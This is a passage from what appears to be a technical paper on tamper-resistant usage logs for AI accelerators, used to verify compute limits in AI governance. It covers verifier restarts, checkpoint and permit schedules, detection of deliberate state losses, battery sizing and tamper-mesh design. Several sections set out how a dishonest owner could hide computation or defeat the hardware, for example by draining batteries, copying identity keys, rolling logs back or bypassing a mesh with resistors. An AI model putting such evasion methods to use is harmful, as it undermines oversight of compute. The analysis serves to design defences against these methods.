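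Several servers run by different parties can provide that resistance. In the scheme by Dinis and colleagues, a server that has just restarted marks its answers as suspicious until it has compared its data with the others. With three servers, one of which may have reverted to old data and one of which may be unreachable, a new epoch number must reach two of them. A lookup then needs two answers if no server is suspicious, and all three if one is. Keshavarzi and Chockler (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, go further by letting servers rebuild their records from one another without durable storage or special counters, provided that rollbacks do not happen too often.

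A copied identity key does more damage than either of these failures. If a program uses the key to impersonate the chip and request a restart, the verifier closes the real chip's epoch. The real chip still has a valid log state and keeps working in the closed epoch, but nobody will collect that epoch's log.

Including the hash of the request in the reply blocks one version of this attack. If the reply contained only *r*, the epoch number and the time, the program could copy *r* from the real chip's request, add its own public key and sign the result with the stolen identity key. The program and the chip would then both accept the verifier's reply, but the verifier would have registered only the program's key. With the hash included, the chip rejects a reply to any request except its own. The hash does not help if the chip is already running, and only a rule that makes the chip stop when it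 lacks regular contact will end such an epoch.

### Why work has to wait for the verifier

The chip should stay idle until an outside party answers, though this may seem harsh when the chip is expensive. Schneier and Kelsey leave open whether to wait, and suggest that some machines could start logging before the server replies, but this would be a serious mistake for a usage log.

Suppose a device can open epochs by itself. The owner runs it at full speed for 20 hours and then drains the battery. At 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the 20-hour run comes to 1.4 × 10^20 operations. The device restarts, opens a new epoch and sits idle. The owner reports only the idle epoch, and every signature in it is valid. The busy epoch is unregistered, meaning the verifier has no record of it. Numbering the epochs does not help, because the device kept the last number in the memory it just lost.

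Petrie and Aarne describe a counting scheme in which a device opens its own sessions, each with a random name and a count of zero, after every power cycle. Their scheme is meant to show how much computation went into a particular output, not a device's total use. Each piece of data comes with a list of the sessions that contributed to it, and data from outside needs either an auditor's explanation or a long delay. Leaving out a session therefore makes its results hard to use. A log of total use has no such safeguard, because the owner can carry a hidden session's results away on a disk.

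Even a short grace period would be unsafe. If a device allowed ten minutes of work before its first contact with the verifier, the owner could drain the battery every ten minutes and keep working indefinitely. The device cannot limit the number of grace periods because draining the battery erases any record of earlier ones. Before contacting the verifier, it can still load firmware, run fixed self-tests and use the network, as long as none of these lets the owner run a program of their choice on the accelerator.

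### How much use a power cut can hide

Waiting for the verifier prevents unregistered epochs but does not recover what happened at the end of the old epoch. The tags on the owner's disk cannot show where the log ended, so an owner with something to hide would hand over the entries up to 705 and claim that the power failed at that point.

*Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) covers this trick on ordinary computers, where an attacker alters a log and then crashes the machine so that the damage looks accidental. The paper's verifier estimates how many entries a normal crash could affect. If the machine's temporary memory holds ten entries, the verifier treats the ten on either side of the apparent end of the log as unreliable and checks that the rest are intact. The scheme also uses a second key that changes at random intervals, which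 makes it hard to wind the log back to an earlier point. Both keys are kept in memory that survives the crash, but an accelerator that has lost its whole log state has neither key, so the last checkpoint is the only firm limit on how far back the damage could go.

The most that one loss can hide is therefore

hidden operations = number of chips × peak rate × time since the last checkpoint.

The H100's peak rate for 8-bit integers is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. With hourly checkpoints, a fleet of 100,000 such chips could do 2 × 10^15 × 3,600 × 100,000 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations between checkpoints. An owner who let the whole fleet lose its state just before each checkpoint would need about 139 such losses to hide 10^26 operations, and 14 to hide the EU's threshold of 10^25. One-minute checkpoints reduce the hidden work to 1.2 × 10^22 operations per loss.

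| Longest time without a checkpoint | Operations hidden by one fleet-wide loss | Fleet-wide losses needed to hide 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8,334 |
| 1 hour | 7.2 × 10^23 | 139 |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1 |

The total hidden working time is about 5.8 days in each of the first three rows, but the owner loses more time to restarts when the intervals are shorter. If every restart takes five minutes, hiding 10^26 operations in one-minute intervals takes 35 days and requires more than 800 million separate state losses, too many for any verifier to accept as accidental.

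These limits hold only if checkpoints arrive on schedule. If the chips keep working while the network is down, the owner can unplug the network for a month and then drain the batteries. The schedule limits hidden use only if the device enforces it or the verifier responds to missing checkpoints.

### Remedies and what they cost an honest owner

Shorter intervals by themselves require little bandwidth or computation. If 100,000 chips each send a 250-byte checkpoint every minute, the verifier receives about 1,700 messages, or 0.4 megabytes, per second. A few servers could check that many signatures. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer can adjust the frequency of contact, even while the system is running, to suit the expected rate of break-ins.

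Work permits make the device enforce the checkpoint schedule. When the verifier receives a checkpoint, it returns a signed receipt that permits a fixed amount of further work. Once the chip has used up that allowance, it stops until the verifier receives its next checkpoint. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences of this kind, with the chip either shutting down or running at reduced capacity when the licence expires. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, measures the allowance in clock cycles. His example licence permits 10^15 cycles, which would last nearly six days at two billion cycles a second.

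A new permit should replace the old allowance rather than add to it. Otherwise an owner could leave a chip idle for a month, report every hour, and build up a month of allowance to use without contact. Petrie warns of similar stockpiling and suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

If permits lasted only a minute, a cable fault would stop an honest owner's whole fleet almost immediately, and at $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $300,000 an hour. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licences that last for days, so that the owner has time to find another channel. Checkpoints can still be more frequent than permits. For example, a chip could report every minute and hold a permit for a day, so an accidental memory loss would leave a gap of about a minute in the log. A dishonest owner could still hide a day's work, but only by first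 stopping the checkpoints for a day, and the verifier can look for long gaps in checkpoints followed by a state loss.

The verifier can also record the chip as having run at its maximum rate from the last checkpoint until the restart or until the permit would have run out, whichever came first. Under a limit on total computation, the owner then gains nothing by hiding work in that gap. For an honest owner, the added computation is usually tiny. If 500 of 100,000 chips lose their state in a year, and each has a one-hour permit, the verifier adds 3.6 × 10^21 operations to the owner's total, less than a millionth of what the fleet could do in that year.

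Without permits, charging can be very unfair. Suppose 1,000 chips spend 60 days in a warehouse and their batteries fail. Charging them at the maximum rate would count 10^25 operations, though they performed none. The owner can avoid this by closing the epoch before switching the chips off for long. To do so, the device can use Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for closing a log, in which it writes a final entry and erases its keys. If it also sends that entry to the verifier in a signed checkpoint, the verifier can be sure that the chip will do no metered work until the next restart, so there is no gap to charge for.

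As an alternative to permits, the verifier can let the chip keep working when checkpoints stop and provisionally count the gap as use at the maximum rate. If the device later reports with its memory intact, the true count replaces this assumed one. The assumed count stands only if the memory has been lost. This method lets an honest owner keep using the chips during a network failure, and it seems the better choice for rules that limit total use. But it does not show what the chip computed during the gap. If a treaty bans a certain kind of training altogether, an owner might willingly accept the maximum count to hide that training, so permits or inspections are then necessary.

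### Telling accidents from concealment

Each single loss could be an accident, but the number of losses is informative. Suppose a site has 1,000 accelerators and 0.5 percent of them lose their state by accident each year, so that the verifier expects five losses. If the accidents are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* losses when λ are expected is

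P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!.

With λ = 5, the probability of 15 or more losses in a year by chance alone is 0.00023, or about two in 10,000. The probability of 10 or more is about 3 percent.

The choice between these thresholds depends on how many sites the verifier watches. With 100 such sites, inspecting after ten losses would send inspectors to about three innocent owners a year. Inspecting after 15 would send them to an innocent owner only about once in 44 years, but would miss more cheating. An owner who caused five deliberate losses would reach 15 only if ten or more accidental losses happened in the same year, which has about a 3 percent chance.

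With one-hour permits, however, those five extra losses would hide only five chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10^19 operations. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with 500 expected losses a year, an alarm threshold with the same false-alarm rate would be about 580, allowing about 80 deliberate losses. These would hide 5.8 × 10^20 operations if each concealed one hour of use, or 1.2 × 10^24, about an eighth of the EU's threshold, if each concealed 90 days. Counting losses therefore prevents very large concealment even in a fleet that seldom reports, and frequent checkpoints make the amount that can be hidden negligible.

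The calculation assumes that accidents are independent, but real ones often are not. A bad batch of batteries or an overheated room can erase 200 memories in a week. A count far above the threshold shows that something other than ordinary, scattered failures happened, but not that the owner caused it. The verifier could compare the losses with those of chips from the same batch at other sites, and check whether a long gap in reporting came before them. An inspector can then examine the batteries and the building's power records. An inspection takes some of an honest owner's staff time and perhaps stops a few machines, so it is a more reasonable response to a suspicious count than an automatic penalty, which would not be justified. The expected rate of losses has to come from experience with large fleets.

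### Sites without a network link

Some data centres keep their accelerators off outside networks for security. A restart can still work there, because the messages are small and can travel on any medium. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version in which couriers carry them on diskettes, and another in which people read about 22 digits over a telephone. The telephone version relies on a person recognising the other speaker, which an accelerator cannot do. An accelerator needs the verifier's full signature, and typing a 64-byte signature takes over a hundred characters, so a file on a storage device is more practical for more than a few chips.

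The delay costs more than the transport. At $3 an hour, a chip that waits two days for a courier loses $144 of computing, and a site where 10,000 chips lost their state at once would lose $1.4 million. The owner cannot avoid the wait by storing signed replies in advance, because nobody can know the device's random number beforehand. A reply that worked without that number could be reused after every later loss, and would bring back unregistered epochs.

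Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, to bring licences into an isolated site. The diodes would speed up the verifier's replies, but requests and checkpoints would still have to leave by another route. Owners may worry that a chip could leak secrets disguised as random numbers. *Embedded Off-Switches* raises this concern about its own design, in which thousands of security blocks together send about 10 kilobytes. A restart request is about a fortieth of that size, and a chip sends one only after a state loss.

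For a large isolated site, it seems better for the verifier to place a few of its own sealed HSMs in the building. They would collect checkpoints, issue epoch numbers and sign restarts, and an inspector would copy their records at each visit. The owner might attack these units too, but a few are easier to guard than 100,000 accelerators. If one lost its memory, it could recover its records from the others, as the servers in Keshavarzi and Chockler's work do.

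### When the verifier is down or refuses

A verifier outage affects a battery-backed fleet much less than a fleet that needs approval at every start. Petrie's design for chips without secure nonvolatile memory requires a fresh signature each time a chip boots, so routine maintenance during an outage would leave machines idle. With batteries, only the chips that lose their state during the outage have to wait. At 500 losses a year in a fleet of 100,000, that is one or two chips a day. If the chips also need permits, however, the whole fleet stops if the outage lasts longer than the permits.

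Losing the verifier's signing key would be worse. If someone destroyed every copy, no chip could restart its log again. Anyone who stole a copy could open epochs and issue permits without leaving a record. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends keeping backups in several places, storing keys in HSMs, and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not expose every chip.

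A verifier that works perfectly can still refuse to sign, which would keep a chip off after a state loss. Any party whose signature is required could use this power to punish a company or put pressure on another country. The power covers only chips that have lost their memory, unless chips also need permits to run. In that case, the party could stop every chip within the life of one permit, and so control chip use as well as record it. This is a strong reason to prefer charging for gaps wherever that is sufficient.

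Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest, among other ways to limit such power, that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips. This arrangement cannot be applied directly to a usage log. If each state kept its own records, an owner could open epoch 8 with one state, drain the battery, open another epoch 8 with a second state, and show inspectors only the log from when the chip was idle. The states would need one shared register of epochs, spread over servers in several countries. Any state could then sign a restart, but only for the next number in the register.

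Requiring signatures from several states makes it harder to restart the log secretly but easier to block a restart. If two of three states must sign, one stolen key is not enough to restart the log, but any two states can block a restart. If all three must sign, any one of them can block it. The choice depends on whether the parties fear secret restarts more than unjust refusals.

Aarne and Petrie also propose a guaranteed minimum of computation that no authority could take away. For chips without a valid log, this minimum has to be very small. At one percent of full speed, 100,000 chips running for a year would perform 6.3 × 10^25 operations, more than six times the EU's threshold. Aarne and Petrie would restrict unconditional use to small clusters with little network bandwidth, which makes it much harder to combine the chips for one large training run. An agreement could also require the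 verifier to answer every valid request within a fixed time and to sign its reasons for any refusal, so that an owner could take the refusal to a court or an arbitrator.

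## Sizing the battery and placing the memory

When a battery dies, the accelerator stops until the verifier restarts the log, and a dishonest owner gains a plausible excuse for missing entries. The battery should therefore outlast the accelerator, including any months in storage. Ordinary lithium cells hold enough charge for that, but heat from the chip beside them is a harder problem.

### How long a battery lasts

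Manufacturers give a cell's capacity in milliampere-hours (mAh). A 1,650 mAh cell can supply one milliampere for 1,650 hours, or one microampere (µA, a thousandth of that) for about 188 years if nothing else drains it. Three things drain the battery here. The SRAM leaks a little current through transistors that are nominally off, the tamper sensors need power, and chemical reactions inside the cell slowly use it up even when nothing is connected, which engineers call self-discharge. While the main supply is on, it normally carries the memory and the sensors, and only self-discharge continues. The formula therefore counts powered and unpowered hours separately:

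life in years = *C* / [*U* × (*M* + *S* + *D*) + *P* × *D*]

*C* is the battery's usable capacity in mAh. *U* is the number of hours per year without main power and *P* is the number with it, so they add up to 8,760. *M* is the memory leakage, *S* is the sensor current and *D* is the battery's self-discharge, all in milliamperes.

Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM Battery* specifies a 3.6 V, 1,650 mAh lithium thionyl chloride cell for the company's Luna card, an HSM that plugs into a server. That is enough to supply about 19 µA for ten years. IBM's 4769 card uses two CR2477 coin cells, which typically hold about 950 mAh each. Over ten years, they could supply 11 µA if wired in series or 22 µA if wired in parallel.

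Some of the charge is unusable because the voltage falls too low before the cell is empty. If this applies to 20 percent of the Thales cell's capacity, and self-discharge takes 1 percent of the full capacity a year, a typical rate at room temperature, then self-discharge amounts to 1.9 µA. That leaves about 13 µA for the memory and sensors, even if the device spends all ten years unplugged.

### Sensors use far more than the memory

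The two copies of the log state take up 160 bytes, or 1,280 bits. If each bit leaks 10 picoamperes (pA, a millionth of a microampere), together they draw about 13 nanoamperes (nA, a thousandth of a microampere). That is less than a thousandth of the current the Thales cell can supply for ten years.

Published measurements and estimates support this assumption, or improve on it. For dense SRAM cells in the most advanced processes, *Optimization and Benchmarking of Monolithically Stackable Gain Cell Memory for Last-Level Cache* (2025) gives leakage of more than 10 pW per cell. At 0.7 V, that is at least 14 pA per cell, which puts the log state at 18 nA or more. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) cites about 0.2 pA per transistor for a process of roughly 10 nm. Even if all six transistors in each SRAM cell leaked at that rate, the log state would draw only 1.5 nA.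 Chipmakers offer both fast, leaky transistors and slower ones that leak less in the same process, which may explain much of the difference.

Memory made in older processes can leak much less. *Toshiba's low leakage SRAM enables fast wake-up from a deep sleep mode* (2014) reports that the company cut leakage to 0.027 pA per bit in a 65 nm process, a thousandth of the conventional level, by using transistors with thick gate insulation and long channels. *A 65nm 16kb SRAM with 131.5pW Leakage at 0.9V*, by Gupta, Truesdell and Calhoun, describes a 16-kilobit memory that leaks about 0.15 nA in total, though it holds almost 13 times as many bits as the log state. Each cell has 13 transistors and is very large by modern standards, but the 1,280 cells needed for the log state would cover only 0.016 square millimetres.

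A designer can still waste current by keeping too much memory powered. *Gain Cell Memory* simulates an 8-kilobyte block in a 7 nm process and attributes about 86 percent of the leakage to the cells and the rest to the circuits around them.

At 10 picowatts a cell, powering the whole block would take about 1.1 µA, some 60 times as much as powering the log state alone. Leakage also roughly doubles with every 10 °C rise, so in a warehouse at 60 °C the log state's 18 nA would become about 0.2 µA.

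The current limits specified for finished products are higher. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures, often keep a 256-bit encryption key in battery-backed memory. AMD's *Encryption Key Battery Backup Circuit* (2022) gives a maximum battery current of 150 nA for one such chip, and Xilinx's *Encryption Key Backup Circuit* (2019) gives the same figure for an older one. That is about 0.6 nA per bit, roughly 60 times the assumed leakage, but a guaranteed maximum has to cover the leakiest chips and the circuits around the key. At that rate, 1,280 bits would draw 0.75 µA, a pessimistic but safe figure for planning.

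The sensors need several times more. STMicroelectronics sells small chips that detect tampering and switch a memory to its battery. The data sheet *STM1404* (2023) gives a battery current of 5.3 µA typically and 8.0 µA at most, not counting the memory. STMicroelectronics gives 2.8 µA for the related STM1403, whose feature list has no temperature sensor, so temperature sensing seems to account for almost half of the STM1404's typical draw. Electronic Specifier's *DS3644* (2010) describes a Maxim chip that combines tamper monitoring with 1,024 bytes of key memory and draws 4 µA. That memory would hold the log state, the outbox, the signing key and the battery-held half of the identity key, which together take 864 bytes.

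| Drain on the battery | Current | Charge used in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Log state at the assumed 10 pA a bit | 0.013 µA | 1.1 mAh |
| Log state, scaled up from AMD's maximum | 0.75 µA | 66 mAh |
| Self-discharge of a 1,650 mAh cell at 1 percent a year | 1.9 µA | 165 mAh |
| DS3644, memory and sensors together | 4 µA | 350 mAh |
| STM1404 at its maximum, without memory | 8.0 µA | 701 mAh |

A tamper mesh that carries a steady current adds to the load, drawing 3 µA with 3 V across one megohm. A cautious design would therefore allow 11 µA for the sensors and 0.75 µA for the memory. At that load, in a device that is never plugged in, the Thales cell lasts 11 years and one CR2477 lasts almost seven.

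In a data centre, the main supply carries the load nearly all the time. If the accelerator is without power for 1 percent of the year, about 88 hours, the formula gives more than 70 years for either cell. No lithium cell lasts that long, because seals and internal parts age. Thales' *Hardware Reference* for another of its cards, the ProtectServer, gives an expected battery life of ten years. In normal use, the replacement date therefore depends on the cell's age and temperature, and halving the sensor current would hardly change it.

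### On the die, beside it or in a separate module

Large chips can already keep battery-backed memory on the die. AMD's *Battery-Backed RAM Key* (2026) describes a 256-bit static RAM array in the company's Versal chips. When the main auxiliary supply goes off, the chip switches the array to a dedicated battery pin, and it can clear the array in response to tampering. An accelerator would need the same extra pin and a small region that stays powered when the rest of the chip is off. The pin is a small addition to a package with thousands of contacts, and the log key would never cross a wire that an owner could probe.

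The small transistors of an advanced process cannot take 3 V directly, so the design would need either a lower-voltage battery or a regulator, which draws some current itself. AMD's evaluation board uses a rechargeable 1.5 V button cell that charges whenever the board has power.

A chip with a separate battery pin may still fail to isolate the region the battery powers. Intel's *High VCCBAT Current when VCC is Powered Down* reports that the battery pin on its Cyclone 10 GX chips can draw up to 120 µA when the main supply is off, 800 times AMD's limit. The fault affects every Cyclone 10 GX device, and Intel plans no fix. A leak of that size would empty the Thales cell in about 19 months and a CR2477 in 11. Designers should measure the battery current of finished chips with every other supply off, including at high temperature, because they cannot repair such a fault after the chips are made.

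A companion chip on the same board or in the same package avoids changing the accelerator's power design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges a secure processor beside the AI chip much easier to achieve soon than a redesign of the AI chip itself, though building the security into the chip could be safer in three to five years. Petrie and Aarne note that separation also helps because different parties may need to design and make the processor and the enclosure. Rival states might insist on such a division. The main reasons to choose an older process are that it tolerates battery voltages and that suitable chips with sensors are already on sale. Its low leakage matters less, since even the leakiest memory uses little of the budget.

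When the log state is stored outside the accelerator, the link between the two chips is the weak point. Analog Devices' *DS3645 4KB Secure Memory with Tamper Protection for Network Server Applications* describes a companion chip with 4,096 bytes of battery-backed memory that other chips read and write over a two-wire bus. If the accelerator computed the log entries and used the companion chip only to store the log state, the log key would cross the board every time the accelerator fetched it. An owner with a probe could also roll the log back by writing an old state into the companion chip, without draining the battery or setting off an alarm.

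The companion chip should therefore compute the entries itself, accept only measurements, and have no command that loads a log state. An owner could still replace the measurements on the wires with smaller ones, so the accelerator can authenticate each measurement with its own key, which it could keep in a battery-backed register like AMD's. Each message also needs a sequence number or a fresh random number from the companion, so that the owner can't replay measurements from an idle hour.

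Alternatively, the link can go inside the barrier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes one tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and the auxiliary processor, with a tamper response that wipes the secrets on both chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the processor close to fragile parts, such as sensors or the channels between chips, as a further obstacle to tampering.

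A separate module could hold the battery, the sensors and the log state for all the accelerators in a server. With eight accelerators per server, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need only 12,500 batteries, and the module could sit in cool air. But its links would run through connectors outside the accelerators' barriers, so every measurement would need authentication, and the accelerators would have to stop whenever the module stopped responding. One dead battery would also end eight logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows for several AI chips in a single enclosure. This would protect the links, but opening the enclosure to repair one chip would erase the state for all of them.

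For a first generation, a companion chip inside the accelerator's barrier looks like the best choice. It requires no new power region on the accelerator die, except perhaps one for a small register that holds the link key. The companion chip's maker can also test the battery current before anyone commits to an expensive accelerator. Moving the log state onto the die makes sense later, when a manufacturer is redesigning the accelerator anyway and can remove the link.

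### Heat and voltage

IBM's 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, and IBM requires surrounding air no warmer than 40 °C and a minimum airflow over the secure module. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts or more gives off over 40 times as much heat. A liquid-cooled plate on top of the chip removes most of that heat, but some spreads through the board, where the battery would sit.

Coin cells such as the CR2477 use lithium and manganese dioxide. They differ from thionyl chloride cells in several ways that matter here, although the exact figures vary by manufacturer:

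| | Lithium coin cell | Lithium thionyl chloride cell |
|---|---|---|
| Self-discharge at room temperature | About 1 percent a year | About 1 percent a year or less |
| Usual temperature range | About −30 to +70 °C, some models to +85 °C | About −55 to +85 °C, special models well above 100 °C |
| Voltage when fresh | About 3.0 V | About 3.6 V |
| Voltage as it empties | Sags gradually towards the end | Stays almost flat, then drops quickly |
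| First load after long storage | Little change | May dip briefly, because a film forms on the lithium |

Self-discharge speeds up with heat. If it rises to 5 percent a year, both the Thales cell and the CR2477 last about 16 years in a device that is almost always plugged in, and at 10 percent a year both last about eight. A larger cell doesn't help, because it loses the same percentage of its capacity each year. Moving the battery to a cooler part of the board or near the air inlet slows the loss, but the wires to it then need protection, since an owner who can reach them can interfere with the supply.

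Heat can also set off the alarm. STMicroelectronics sets the STM1404's upper temperature limit at 80, 85 or 95 °C, with a tolerance of ±5 °C. A chip with the 80 °C setting might therefore erase the log at 75 °C, which the board near a heavily loaded accelerator may well reach. The DS3645 also raises an alarm when the temperature changes faster than a programmed limit. Because an accelerator can go from idle to full power almost instantly, the designer has to choose that limit from measurements on the actual board.

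The voltage reading that marks a nearly empty cell depends on the cell's chemistry and on the circuit between the cell and the meter. Thales considers the Luna's cell finished at 3.1 V across the terminals, which the Luna's software reports as 2.75 V because a regulator lowers the voltage before it is measured. IBM's card gives a low-battery warning below 2.75 V and treats the batteries as dead below 2.0 V. IBM's *4767 PCIe Installation* put the dead point for the card's predecessor at 2.4 V. A reading of 2.9 V at the terminals would therefore mean a healthy coin cell but a worn-out thionyl chloride cell.

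The STM1404 works between 2.2 and 3.6 V. Its data sheet recommends a diode between the battery and the chip, which lowers the voltage by about 0.2 V. The diode brings a fresh 3.68 V thionyl chloride cell within the limit, but it reduces the useful range of a coin cell, because the chip's 2.0 V alarm triggers while the cell is still at 2.2 V. The manufacturer offers low-battery thresholds of 2.3 or 2.5 V for coin cells and 3.2 V for thionyl chloride. The 3.2 V threshold gives less notice than it might seem to, because a thionyl chloride cell stays near its full voltage for most of its life. The STM1404 also checks for a low battery only at power-up, so an accelerator that runs for a year without a restart needs a separate check.

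A battery below its threshold may no longer power the sensors reliably but can still preserve the memory. The ten chips that Gupta and colleagues tested kept their data down to an average of 0.16 V. A weak battery could therefore leave a readable log key behind a barrier whose sensors had stopped working. The device should erase the log state at a voltage where the sensors still work. The DS3645 can do this because it treats a low battery as a tamper event. Thales considers the data in a ProtectServer card's memory suspect if the card has a low battery and has been without main power. A device that keeps usage logs should be stricter and report the state as lost.

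### Storage before installation

The battery is the only power source between the factory and the data centre. With the cautious figures above, six months of storage would use about 60 mAh, which is 4 percent of the Thales cell's capacity or 6 percent of a CR2477's. With a leak like the Cyclone's, the same six months would use about a third of the Thales cell's capacity and more than half of the CR2477's.

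A device that has nothing to protect yet could avoid this drain. Thales' *SafeNet ProtectServer PCIe HSM Installation* recommends using a jumper to disconnect the battery when storing a card that holds no keys. Maxim Integrated's *DS3640 DeepCover Security Manager with I2C Interface* lists a "freshness seal" among the chip's parts. This type of circuit generally keeps the battery disconnected until the first power-up. An accelerator has no log state before the verifier opens its first epoch, so it could also ship with its battery disconnected.

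But then nobody would know whether someone had opened the device in transit. An owner, or a supplier working with the owner, could fit a hidden wire before the barrier was active and let the verifier start an apparently normal log. IBM's factory-loaded device key guards against this. The battery-held half of a combined identity key would do the same for an accelerator, since it survives only if the battery and the barrier have worked throughout transit. This protection seems well worth using 4 to 6 percent of a battery.

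The factory must solder the board first, then fit the battery, then load the key. Soldering heats the board to about 260 °C, and IBM warns against heating its battery cells above 100 °C. The STM1404 also does not respond to tampering until its main supply has come on once, so a board that left the factory with a battery but had never had main power would look protected while its tamper response was off.

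Cold is a risk in transit. IBM allows its card to be shipped at temperatures down to −34 °C and packs it with bags of insulating gel. The STM1404's lower alarm can be set at −25 or −35 °C, with a tolerance of 5 °C. Even at the colder setting, the alarm might erase a key at −30 °C, so a device with this chip would need a warmer shipping limit than IBM's.

### When a capacitor is enough

A capacitor stores much less energy than a battery, but it recharges whenever the main supply returns. With capacitance *C* in farads and a constant current *I*, its voltage falls from *V*₁ to *V*₂ in

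*t* = *C* × (*V*₁ − *V*₂) / *I*.

A 1-farad capacitor that supplies 20 µA as it falls from 3.3 to 2.0 V lasts 1 × 1.3 / 0.00002 = 65,000 seconds, or about 18 hours. That is enough for a board swap or an ordinary power cut. Powering the sensors for a month in a shipping container would take 40 farads, and capacitors of that size often leak more current than the sensors draw.

The capacitor would last much longer if it powered only the memory and not the sensors. At AMD's limit of 0.15 µA, the formula gives 100 days, but a 1-farad capacitor typically leaks a microampere or more itself, which reduces this to about 13 days. With the sensors off, an owner could open the unplugged device while the log key was still in memory, so the extra time isn't worth the risk.

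A data centre that never leaves its accelerators unplugged for long could use capacitors instead of batteries, which age. But the verifier would have to restart the log after any long repair or delivery, and would have no proof from the device that its barrier had stayed intact on the way from the factory. Routine restarts would also be common enough to hide deliberate ones.

A small capacitor is useful alongside a battery. The ProtectServer's capacitors preserve its keys for about 30 seconds after someone disconnects the battery, which would also cover a loose contact during transport. At the cautious load of about 12 µA, lasting 30 seconds requires less than 300 microfarads. The STM1404's data sheet also recommends a capacitor, to keep the circuit powered for a while if an intruder shorts either supply to ground. The designer should make the capacitor large enough for the device to finish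 erasing its secrets, but no larger than the planned interruptions require.

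## Building and testing the tamper barrier

A battery can keep tamper sensors running for ten years, but the sensors protect the log only if nobody can reach its key without disturbing one of them. Most HSMs rely mainly on a tamper mesh, a fine pattern of conductors around the protected circuits. IBM's 4769 is small and cool enough for a mesh to enclose its secure module completely, but an accelerator may give off 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to pass through the barrier.

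### How a tamper mesh works

A mesh consists of one or more long, thin tracks that run back and forth across a flexible sheet. The manufacturer wraps the sheet around the circuit board, connects the tracks to a monitoring circuit inside, and usually sets the package in opaque resin. A drill that comes through the sheet cuts a track or presses two together, which changes the mesh's electrical resistance.

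A cut is easy to recognise because the current stops. A short circuit between neighbouring tracks may bypass only a small part of the mesh, and warming can hide the small drop in resistance. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree, so a swing of 50 °C changes it by 20 percent. One remedy is to compare two halves of the mesh. With 3 V across two halves of equal resistance in series, the point between them sits at 1.5 V and stays there as long as both halves warm equally. A short circuit that bypasses 2 percent of one half moves that point by 15 millivolts.

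The alarm threshold must be below that shift but above any shift caused by normal use. This is harder on an accelerator, where the board is much hotter near the chip. If one half of a copper mesh is 10 °C warmer than the other, the midpoint voltage shifts by 29 millivolts, about twice the shift caused by the short circuit. The designer can avoid this by running the tracks of both halves side by side, so they warm together.

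Designers must also choose how long a disturbance has to last before the monitoring circuit raises an alarm. Some microcontrollers with tamper inputs allow a setting from about 4 milliseconds to a second. A longer setting prevents false alarms from electrical noise but gives an intruder more time. The same chips can send a constantly changing signal through a track and check that it returns, which is harder to imitate than a steady voltage.

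Track width and spacing determine the smallest hole that is certain to cut a track. A hole does the least damage when its centre lies in the gap between two tracks. If the tracks have width *w* and the gaps have width *g*, the hole has to reach a diameter of

*d* = 2*w* + *g*

before it cuts either neighbour completely. A second layer of tracks that covers the gaps in the first reduces this to 2*w*. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, cite a payment-industry requirement for tracks about 0.15 mm wide, which corresponds to a hole of 0.3 mm. They estimate a similar limit for the mesh around IBM's cards, which has four layers. An HSM from HP's Atalla line had tracks and gaps of 1 mm, so a single layer of its mesh would be certain to detect only holes of 3 mm or more.

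Immler and colleagues consider 0.3 mm small enough for most purposes. A drill of that diameter reaches at most 4.5 mm deep, and probing needles long enough to reach deeper have shafts about 0.5 mm thick. Some manufacturers can make tracks as narrow as 0.025 mm, but finer tracks break more often during production, and a mesh around an accelerator board needs many more metres of track than one around an HSM.

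Fine copper tracks also draw a lot of current. A sheet 14 centimetres square, with tracks and gaps of 0.1 mm, holds about 98 metres of track. If the copper is 0.024 mm thick, its resistance is roughly 700 ohms, and a steady 3 V would drain the 1,650 mAh Thales cell in 16 days. Designers can use a more resistive ink or measure in short pulses. Measuring for 10 microseconds in every 10 milliseconds reduces the average current to about 4 microamperes, which fits the battery budget.

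Resistance measurements have two other weaknesses, according to Immler and colleagues. They detect changes only in the tracks themselves, and an intruder can hide a bypassed section behind a resistor of the same value. Measuring capacitance, the ability of two separated conductors to store charge, reduces both problems. Objects near the tracks also affect capacitance, and its values are so small that they are hard to match with a substitute part.

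The owner of a large fleet can also dismantle some units to learn where the tracks run. Immler and colleagues report that the layout of IBM's mesh varies from one device to the next, which makes what the owner learns less useful on other units. The HP module had a single loop, and its layout did not vary in this way. Variation between units seems worth paying for when protecting usage logs.

### What the other sensors guard against

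A mesh does not detect an attack that leaves it intact, such as freezing the whole device. Other sensors cover these cases, but an accelerator's normal operation can resemble several of the attacks:

| Sensor | What it guards against | Complication on an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Cold that makes SRAM keep its contents after a power loss | Cold during transport |
| High temperature | Heat that softens resin or pushes circuits outside their working range | The board may run close to the limit |
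| Rate of temperature change | Sudden freezing | The chip can go from idle to full power almost instantly |
| Voltage | Dips and spikes that make a circuit skip a security check | Changes in load disturb the supply |
| Clock frequency | A slowed clock that delays the alarm logic | Few |
| Light | An opened enclosure, or a laser aimed at a chip | Cooling vents may let in light |
| Radiation | Altered bits, or stored values that outlast a power loss | Security scanners in transit |

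Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each set off the response, so that an attacker cannot disable the barrier by attacking a single point.

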